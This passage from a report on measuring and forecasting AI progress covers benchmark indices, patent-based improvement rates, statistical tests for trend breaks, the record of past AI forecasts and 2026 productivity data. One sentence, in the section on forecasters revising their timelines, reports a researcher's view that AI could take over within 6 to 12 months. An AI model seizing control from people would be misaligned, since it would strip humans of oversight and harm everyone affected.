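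The table converts very different series into this unit. The first three rates come from a study of patents and the fourth from a study of AI benchmarks, both described below. The last is an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite for the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score.

| What improves | Yearly change in logs | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and containers | 0.07 | 9.5 years |
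| Average technology in the patent study | 0.19 | 3.6 years |
| Computer chips | 0.37 | 1.9 years |
| Length of task that AI can finish | 2.0 | 4 months |
| AI performance per dollar | 2.6 | 3 months |

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices for a given level of performance are falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Measuring progress in a common unit makes this comparison possible, but the same rate of progress can be more valuable in one field than in another. For example, AI could become able to finish tasks twice as long without doubling anyone's output.

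Test scores must also be converted because they cannot exceed 100 percent. Going from 50 to 58 percent is a small gain, while going from 90 to 98 percent removes four-fifths of the remaining errors. The usual conversion is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction, which makes the first gain 0.3 and the second 1.7.

Percentile ranks are a poor unit for tracking progress across many fields. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five measures of how much AI could affect 831 occupations or is already used in them. Three are theoretical, and two use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. BLS ranks the occupations on each measure, takes the median rank for each of the two kinds, and sorts the occupations into four groups from low to very high. A jobseeker can use these groups to compare two careers, but no rank would change if AI became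 twice as useful in every occupation. The theoretical measures are also based on AI no more capable than that of mid-2023.

### Weights and a timetable

An unweighted average gives a small field as much influence as a large one. The rates in the next table come from the patent study, and the spending shares are invented.

| Field | Yearly rate in logs | Equal weights | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
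| Network management software | 2.29 | 20% | 2% |
| Semiconductor devices | 0.43 | 20% | 8% |
| Combustion engines | 0.14 | 20% | 30% |
| Packaging and containers | 0.07 | 20% | 30% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 0.07 | 20% | 30% |
| **Average** | | **0.60** | **0.17** |

If all fields are weighted equally, one software field accounts for three-quarters of the average. Weighting by spending suits a projection of output, and weighting by employment suits a projection of jobs. Even a well-weighted average will overstate the effect on output if the slow fields limit what the others can add to it, so it helps to publish the median rate too.

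The weights change over time because spending often moves away from whatever gets cheap. A forecaster can hold them fixed for a year, update them on a set date, and publish that year's figure with both the old and new weights.

The update schedule should suit each measure. Annual updates are reasonable for employment and patent data, but AI benchmarks can go out of date within months and need checking at least quarterly. Old figures should be kept, because some indices revise their past values.

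### Rates estimated from patents

Few technologies have long records of measured performance. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to estimate improvement rates without them, using 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015. Patent offices had classified these patents under both a US and an international system. Wherever a US class and an international class shared at least 100 patents, the researchers treated the shared patents as one technology domain. This gave 1,757 domains, which contain 97 percent of the patents.

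They then measured how central each patent is in the network of citations. A patent is central if it lies on many of the citation chains that connect earlier inventions to later ones. To compare patents of different ages and fields, they checked each against randomly rewired versions of the network and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. For 30 technologies with measured performance, they fitted the yearly rate of improvement to the average centrality X of the domain's patents:

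rate = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

An average centrality of 0.5 gives a rate of 15 percent, while 0.4 gives 8 percent and 0.6 gives 29 percent, so an error of 0.1 in average centrality can nearly halve or double the estimate. These figures leave out a small correction for averaging in logs.

The average domain improves by 19 percent a year, and 83 percent of domains improve by less than 25 percent. Only 201 of the 1,757 domains improve faster than computer chips. The slowest is mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 1.9 percent, and the twenty fastest all involve software. These rates are exponents, so the top one, 229 percent, implies about a tenfold improvement every year. The number of patents in a domain explains only about 2 percent of the variation in speed, so a large number of patents is a poor sign that a field is improving quickly.

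The software figures deserve the least trust. Singh and colleagues say that hardly anyone has measured long-run performance in software or clinical medicine, so the formula's estimates for software rest mostly on data from other technologies. An earlier patent model explained 76 percent of the variation in improvement rates across 28 technologies, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), but it had been fitted to those same 28.

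A bigger drawback for tracking is that the method assigns each domain one constant rate, so it cannot detect a trend break. Its patent data end in 2015, two years before the transformer was introduced, and it needs three years of later citations to score a patent. It works best as a reference for typical rates of improvement. A forecaster can use it to check whether a list of fields contains too many fast-improving ones, or to choose a starting rate for a field that nobody has measured.

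### Breakthrough patents and the need for hindsight

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy look for breakthroughs directly in the wording of American patents since 1840. They compare patents with one another, giving extra weight to terms that were rare when the patent was filed. They measure a patent's importance by dividing its similarity to patents from the following years, up to ten, by its similarity to those from the preceding five, and they call the top tenth breakthroughs.

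Counting breakthroughs by year and industry shows waves of invention in the second half of the nineteenth century, in the 1920s and 1930s, and after 1980. This is a good way to date past breakthroughs, and it does not depend on citations, which were scarce before the mid-twentieth century.

The score cannot identify a breakthrough as it happens. Suppose two patents differ equally from earlier ones, each with a backward similarity of 10. Over the next decade, one attracts imitators and reaches a forward similarity of 30, while the other reaches 5. Their scores are then 3 and 0.5, but at filing only their backward similarity was known, and it was the same. Most unusual patents probably never attract many imitators. A forecaster in 2026 could use backward similarity to list unusual inventions, but would have to wait until the 2030s to learn which ones mattered.

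Patents can also miss advances in AI, because companies can keep a new training method secret or publish it without patenting it.

### Job adverts and earnings calls

In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2025), Nicholas Bloom, Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani, Josh Lerner and Ahmed Tahoun track how technologies spread after they are invented. They search patents for technical phrases that were new at the time, check which phrases executives later discussed in earnings calls with investors, and count the job adverts that mention those phrases. The adverts show where firms are hiring for a technology and what qualifications they want.

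Researchers found that 56 percent of the technologies with the largest economic impact came from two places, Silicon Valley and the corridor of cities in the American Northeast. Hiring then spread outwards, but took around 50 years to disperse fully. The first jobs went mostly to highly skilled people, and the average skill level fell as the technologies matured.

Counting phrases in job adverts and executives' remarks is valuable for a ten-year projection because it measures diffusion, which benchmarks miss. The counts also update quickly, since new adverts appear every day. But a phrase has to exist before anyone can count it, and executives may mention a fashionable technology that their firms barely use. A technology that replaces workers could also spread while the number of adverts falls. For example, counting adverts for "prompt engineers" would be little help in detecting a company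 that had stopped hiring translators. The counts therefore need to be paired with a measure of use, such as a survey of firms.

### Combined indices for AI

Benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single one can cover a decade. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many short records into a long one. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

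1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A steep slope means the questions are about equally hard, so scores rise from near zero to near 100 percent over a small range of capability.

Ho and colleagues found the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Because only differences in C and D matter, the researchers set one old benchmark's difficulty to zero and its slope to one.

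The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 0.67. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about one year's progress on this scale. The method doesn't use release dates to fit the scores, so it doesn't force progress to look steady. The scores also track METR's time horizons closely, and one year's progress corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. The record rose 24 points in the fifteen months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. Fable 5.2's score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but Bogaart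 and colleagues caution that it is just one data point.

An overall index score hides uneven progress across fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, with 166 points, it scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Someone projecting demand for programmers would want the software engineering score.

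The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. The index leaves out price and speed, and developers can train models for particular tests.

Another combined index, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), ranked GPT-6 Astra lower than ECI did. In September 2026 the model scored 61 points on that index, level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1, while ECI placed it ahead of both. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the same model at about 57. A released model is unlikely to get that much worse in two months, so the index had presumably changed. The model's ECI score also changed, rising from 166 to 169. Anyone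 who compared one model's September score with another's November score would mistake such revisions for progress or decline. It is safer to download the whole series again at every update.

Both indices ranked Fable 5.2 as the best public model in November. For a projection, how fast the best models improve matters more than which one ranks first, and it is also more likely to be consistent across indices. Epoch AI now also publishes the probability that one model is truly better than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which would be too low to count as proof of progress.

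For the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, first published in June 2025, experts rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and handling objects. The scale runs from level 1 to level 5, which is roughly full human ability. As of late 2024, they put AI at level 2 or 3 on every ability. The OECD drew the abilities from human psychology rather than from available tests, so they include social skills and physical work, which ECI mostly lacks. But with only five levels, AI could improve a great deal without moving up one. The levels also may not be equally far apart, so nobody can use them to calculate a yearly rate of progress.

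Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI, reports many measures separately. Its 2025 edition found that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 4 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2024. The report is a convenient place to find measures, but its editors choose each year which ones to feature, so a forecaster who relies on the headline results has no guarantee of tracking the same measures from year to year.

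These indices don't replace testing models directly on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of ECI, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### Telling a trend break from noise

With enough series, some will always seem to be accelerating. Suppose a forecaster follows 50 independent fields, none of which has changed pace, and tests each at the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm is

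1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92 percent

On average, 2.5 fields will appear to break trend by chance. A forecaster who then writes about the two or three fields that "broke trend" may be describing only noise.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent false-alarm rate by the number of series. Each field's test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and the chance of any false alarm across all the fields falls to 4.9 percent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a field must now be 3.1 standard errors above its old pace instead of 1.6.

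The price is slower detection. Let K be the noise in a field's yearly change, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, and suppose that its average yearly improvement really rises by d. After n years, the average of the new changes has a standard error of K ÷ √n. The number of years needed for an 80 percent chance of catching the change is therefore

n = ((z + 0.84) × K ÷ d)²

where z is 1.645 for a single test and 3.09 for one of fifty.

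| Size of the speed-up | Years to detect, one series at 5% | Years to detect, one of fifty at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the yearly noise | 25 | 62 |
| Equal to the noise | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Twice the noise | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Four times the noise | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The correction makes detection take two and a half times as long. For a speed-up equal to the noise, the wait exceeds the length of a ten-year projection. (The formula assumes that the old pace is known exactly and that the forecaster tests once. Uncertainty about the old pace makes the wait longer, and testing again every quarter adds more false alarms.)

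A forecaster who can tolerate a few false alarms can use a less strict rule from the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg. Each field's p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce a change at least as large as the one observed. The forecaster sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its position × 0.10 ÷ 50, and flags every field up to that point. On average, at most 10 percent of flagged fields will be false alarms. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.003, 0.007 and 0.009, and the other 45 are above 0.1, this rule flags all five fields, while Bonferroni's flags only the first two.

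Another option is to screen at the 5 percent level and then test the flagged fields again on the next year's data alone. Both tests will flag an unchanged field one time in 400, so across 50 fields the chance of at least one false alarm is 12 percent. The second test delays the result by a year, but a forecaster can use that time to check whether the flagged field has a new method or just a new way of measuring progress.

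All these figures assume that the fields are independent, but AI fields share tools, chips and developers. If all 50 series moved together, the chance of a false alarm would be only 5 percent, but any false alarm would appear in all 50 at once and look like a general acceleration. If the noise in any two fields has a correlation of 0.5, the average of 50 fields is about as noisy as the average of two independent ones. Adding more software benchmarks to such a list would hardly reduce the noise in the average, while adding fields with unrelated sources of error would reduce it much more.

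Ho and colleagues tested how well their index detects acceleration. They simulated years of benchmark results in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, fitted two straight lines with a break between them, and raised an alarm if the later line was steep enough. With realistic noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. But when nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average, with rates between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record.

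An alarm from this method is therefore weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that progress has just doubled in speed, and that the method never misses a real doubling. In 1,000 such periods, the method would raise 100 true alarms and 342 false ones, so an alarm would be right 23 percent of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, which seems right.

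On real data, the same method found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024, just below the preset threshold of a doubling. Reasoning models, the likely cause, came out some months later, so the estimated date of a break can also be off. Counting 2.00 as a break but not 1.95 is arbitrary, but a forecaster who moves the threshold after seeing the result can no longer state a false-alarm rate.

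### Tests that reach their ceiling

A benchmark stops measuring progress once models can answer nearly everything. ARC-AGI-3 reached that point unusually fast. The test puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and goals by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, but leading AI models scored below 1 percent.

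The next results need two columns because the foundation scored GPT-6 Astra twice, once on its standard setup and once on a setup adapted to the provider's models, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The November scores come from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, which quotes the foundation on GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | below 1% | – |
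| GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

On the adapted setup, models had saturated the test by October, so scores there don't show the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to its successor. On the standard setup, the successor scores almost 8 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 leads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported only the 99.9 percent score from the adapted setup and said that the model saturates the test.

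The standard setup compares models on equal terms, while the adapted setup comes closer to what a model can do with software built around it, which is how many firms will use it. A series that switches from one to the other would show a jump that partly reflects the change of setup, so step 2 of the procedure has to specify which one is used. A forecaster who wants both can keep two series.

An annual reading in March would have recorded a score at the floor in 2026 and very probably one at or near the ceiling in 2027. Neither score would show how fast the models had improved in between. Epoch AI's separate mathematics and software indices include a model only if it scores between 5 and 95 percent on at least two benchmarks in the relevant field. A forecaster can use the same limits to decide when to stop relying on a test.

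A test can saturate quickly even if AI progress has not sped up. In Ho and colleagues' model, a score goes from 5 to 95 percent when capability rises by 5.9 ÷ α, where α is the test's slope. At the normal pace of 0.55 units a year, this takes 10.7 ÷ α years, which is more than a decade for a test with a slope of 1 but about six months for one with a slope of 20. A new test's slope is hard to know in advance because no one can measure it until models reach the steep part of the curve.

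To keep a series going, the forecaster should add a harder test before scores on the old one approach 100 percent, and run several models on both. If a model scores 90 percent on the old test and 10 percent on the new one, converting the scores as before gives 2.2 and −2.2. The new test is therefore 4.4 units harder, assuming the two tests have equal slopes. A later model that scores 40 percent on the new test would have scored about 98 percent on the old one. The forecaster cannot join the two series unless at least one model takes both tests while its scores on them are informative.

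Some fields are running short of harder tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes one successor, which consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, and the statements are written in a form that a computer can check. Scores on such a test have room to rise, but nobody knows how hard its problems are until someone solves them. Once a solution is public, later models may have seen it in training, so solved problems would have to be removed from the test and the forecaster would have to link the series again.

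## How accurately people have forecast AI advances

AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 169 people in a forecasting tournament how likely AI was to win gold by 2025. The superforecasters among them put the chance at 2.3 percent, and the others, who were experts in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons or pandemics, put it at 8.6 percent.

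The Forecasting Research Institute published an evaluation of its tournament in September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks: the Olympiad, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The probabilities in this table come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the Brier scores are calculated from them.

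| Result that AI reached | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | **0.82** | **0.58** |

### Scoring a forecast

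The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 2.3 percent for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

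(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The second term comes from chance, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it.

On these four questions, both groups did much worse than someone who answered "50 percent" every time. But that strategy looks good only on surprising events. Suppose a forecaster gives 2.3 percent to each of 43 unrelated events and one of them happens, about as many as expected. The forecaster's score on that event is 0.95, but the average over all 43 is 0.023, about a tenth of the score for always answering 50 percent. Someone who looked only at the event that happened would wrongly conclude that this excellent forecaster was very bad.

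The Olympiad result alone therefore proves little. If superforecasters had correctly given each of 38 independent events a 2.3 percent chance, there would still have been a 59 percent chance that at least one happened. The question was also more likely than others to produce an embarrassing result, because it asked for a year. Such a question resolves early only if the event happens early, while similar questions about events that have not happened, such as the arrival of the first advanced AI, stay open and have not yet counted against any forecaster.

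The four AI questions together are stronger evidence. If they were independent, the chance of AI reaching all four results would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But they weren't independent, because the same few models produced all the results. If all four results depended on how fast language models improved, the chance of reaching them all could have been as high as 2.3 percent for superforecasters and 8.6 percent for experts. Forecasters very probably underestimated AI progress, but their four underestimates were closer to a single mistake than to four separate ones.

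### What the tournament found outside AI

The experts were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Green technology accounts for some of this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

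The experts were therefore more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology. This optimism brought their forecasts closer to the outcomes on AI but further from them on hydrogen and carbon capture. This suggests that they did better on AI partly because they expected fast progress in general, and AI happened to progress fast. Anyone who took the AI results as a reason to always prefer experts to superforecasters would have had worse forecasts on the climate questions.

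Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to do slightly better than the no-change rule but not better than the trend. The institute points out that the questions suited simple rules, because many were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. Even so, the result weakens the argument for replacing a measured trend with expert judgement in a central case.

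### Forecasts made in 2025

By 2025 forecasters had seen ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, but most still underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

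| What people forecast | Forecast | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI finishes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
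| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | Most forecasters | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most people about both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was even further off. He had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97 percent until 2030.

The forecasts further down the table missed by less. Benchmark scores were far above the forecasts, revenue was modestly above them, and the share of work done with AI exceeded the forecast by less than two percentage points. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely rapid progress, underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026 may instead turn out too high.

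One of the two reasons Todd gives for his errors is that he treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. If a score has gone from 2 to 4 percent, the same amount of progress should take it from 10 to about 20 percent, not to 12.

The other reason was that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose an ability doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four on the new one. After 21 months it has grown 8-fold or 38-fold, and the forecast halfway between them on a log scale is 17-fold. That forecast is sensible if both trends are equally likely, but it will be off by a factor of about two whichever one holds. The faster trend continued, so all the forecasts he made this way were too low.

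That makes his record less bad than it looks. Three of the five formal forecasts he scored came within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80 percent ranges, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer of five right about a quarter of the time.

Todd suggests assuming that when company leaders expect an advance within six months, it will take six to 18 months. Nobody has tested whether the same ratio holds over longer periods. If it did, an advance that a chief executive predicted for year 3 of a ten-year projection would arrive between year 3 and year 9, a range that covers most of the projection.

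### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of researchers have run longer than any panel. Respondents estimate the date by which there is a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task, or a similar milestone.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | – | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

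The 2023 survey is from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and the 2019 row is from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The median date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. According to an August 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models surprised most experts in both 2022 and 2023.

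The dates have not always moved in the same direction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll in which the median expert's date for even odds fell between 2040 and 2050. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 was in the same range, about a decade after a short version of that paper appeared in 2014. When researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076.

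The wording of the question affects forecasts as much as a year of news does. The published version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a median date of 2116 for when all occupations could be fully automated, 69 years after its date for machines outperforming people at every task. That gap is hard to explain by capability, since machines that outperform people at every task would seem to have little left to learn. The full-automation date had been 2164 a year earlier, so it moved even more than the date for tasks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, different wordings of the same definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

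AI Impacts ran another survey of researchers in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers still expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

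A median date gives little information about the next two years, even when it appears to be off by 28 years, as this one does. If the chance were constant from year to year, a median of 2054 would imply a rate of 0.024 a year and about a 4 percent chance of success by September 2026. Todd, who paid close attention to AI, gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027, which earned him a Brier score of 0.86. The two forecasts were about equally bad, although the researchers' date sounds much more foolish.

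### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), whose authors include Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, describes a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. Many of the questions resolve within a few years, whereas a survey about the 2040s cannot be scored for decades. For one of the first sets of questions, LEAP collected answers in August and September 2025 from 277 experts (60 of them economists), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Because all three groups answered the same questions at the same time, their accuracy can be compared directly.

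The median expert on the panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. At a constant rate, this means about a 6 percent chance in the first year, and AI did so in about a year. The panel's forecast for 2026 was therefore little better than the survey's, although its median date was about 17 years earlier.

The panel's questions about the use of AI are more relevant to economic projections. The median expert expects AI to assist in 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when the forecast was made, and to use 7 percent of the country's electricity, about seven times as much as in 2025. These forecasts concern diffusion, which people have so far predicted better than benchmark scores. Comparing them with the outcomes in a few years will show whether that better record was luck.

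AI systems have also begun to build a forecasting record. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in the summer of 2026, a lead easily explained by chance. If this result holds up, an agency could use bots to reforecast its assumptions about AI every week for very little money. However, a lead on questions that resolve within months would not show who is better at ten-year forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so short-run accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust.

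The other group is employees of AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of staff at Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Over half the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then. By 2030, one group will have proved less accurate on the first question. Both could be right on the second, since they do different jobs.

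### Predictions that came true late or not at all

Forecasters have also expected too much, as the first generation of AI researchers often did. Herbert Simon, who had also made the chess prediction with Allen Newell, wrote in 1965 that machines would within twenty years be able to do any work a man can do. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, a small one with an employee in each car to monitor safety.

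AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and four of those had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's view, from 2016, that radiologists would soon be obsolete
- a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025
- Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
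- a prediction by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The only successful prediction was the gold medal at the Olympiad. The site grades each prediction against its deadline, so one that comes true three months late counts as a failure. Amodei, Musk and Altman all run AI companies, but this record could still be consistent with Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. If events that leaders predict within six months usually take six to 18, most of their predictions will fail this test even though the leaders were roughly right about direction and speed.

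People have tended to underestimate AI's progress on mathematics, programming and exam questions, where a computer can check the answer, and to overestimate its ability to replace radiologists, drivers or office workers. Some tasks in these jobs need a licence, a physical body or someone who can be held responsible. Simon and Newell's prediction about chess is an exception, because it was also too early, but the pattern fits the smaller surprises in how much people use AI at work.

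### Choosing forecasts after the fact

Todd found mostly underestimates, and the AI Forecast Ledger found mostly overestimates. Both results depend partly on which forecasts people choose to look at.

Articles about breakthroughs that nobody saw coming usually make forecasters look less accurate than they were, because they leave out the possible advances that did not happen. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 possible advances a 10 percent chance, and ten of them happen. Judged on those ten alone, the forecaster badly underestimated every one, with a Brier score of 0.81 (lower is better). But the other 90 score 0.01 each, so the average over all 100 is 0.09, the best possible for anyone who could not tell in advance which ten would happen.

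Choosing forecasts by forecaster instead of by event creates the opposite bias. Suppose 100 people predict the date of an advance, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of five years. The five who predict the earliest dates will be about ten years too early on average, and they will also get most of the attention. The AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, so it would show mostly failures even if forecasters as a whole were unbiased.

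Neither problem affects questions fixed in advance, so the 2022 tournament and the expert panel deserve more weight than any collection of famous quotations. Todd's results deserve a weight somewhere in between, because his formal forecasts answered the panel's questions, which he did not choose, but he decided which of the wider set of forecasts to discuss. The benchmark questions also favour fields where AI improves quickly.

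A forecaster who has underestimated AI progress should also be careful about correcting for it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several prominent forecasters bringing their dates forward again after new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Todd corrected the two mistakes he had found by the end of 2025, and his forecasts since then have been more accurate. Someone who adjusts forecasts like these again for the errors of 2022 may be counting the same evidence twice.

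### Productivity in 2026

If unexpected advances in AI had already affected the economy, they should appear in labour productivity, or output per hour. In American nonfarm business, labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Data for a single quarter are very noisy, so longer periods are more useful.

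| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Even the first estimate of third-quarter productivity growth, 3.6 percent, was higher than expected, dpa-AFX reported in *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges More Than Expected In Q3* (2026). That estimate rose by 1.3 points in about a month. The estimate for the whole year also rose, from the 2.1 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent. That 0.3-point revision is three times the 0.1 point that CBO allows for AI.

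Measured in time, the surprise in capability was larger than the surprise in productivity. FrontierMath scores reached 94 percent more than three years before Todd expected them to reach about that level. Productivity grew 2.4 percent in a year, which would have taken 13 months at the long-run rate of 2.2 percent and 19 months at the 2007–2019 rate. Productivity therefore ended that year one to seven months ahead of forecast, depending on which rate the forecaster extended.

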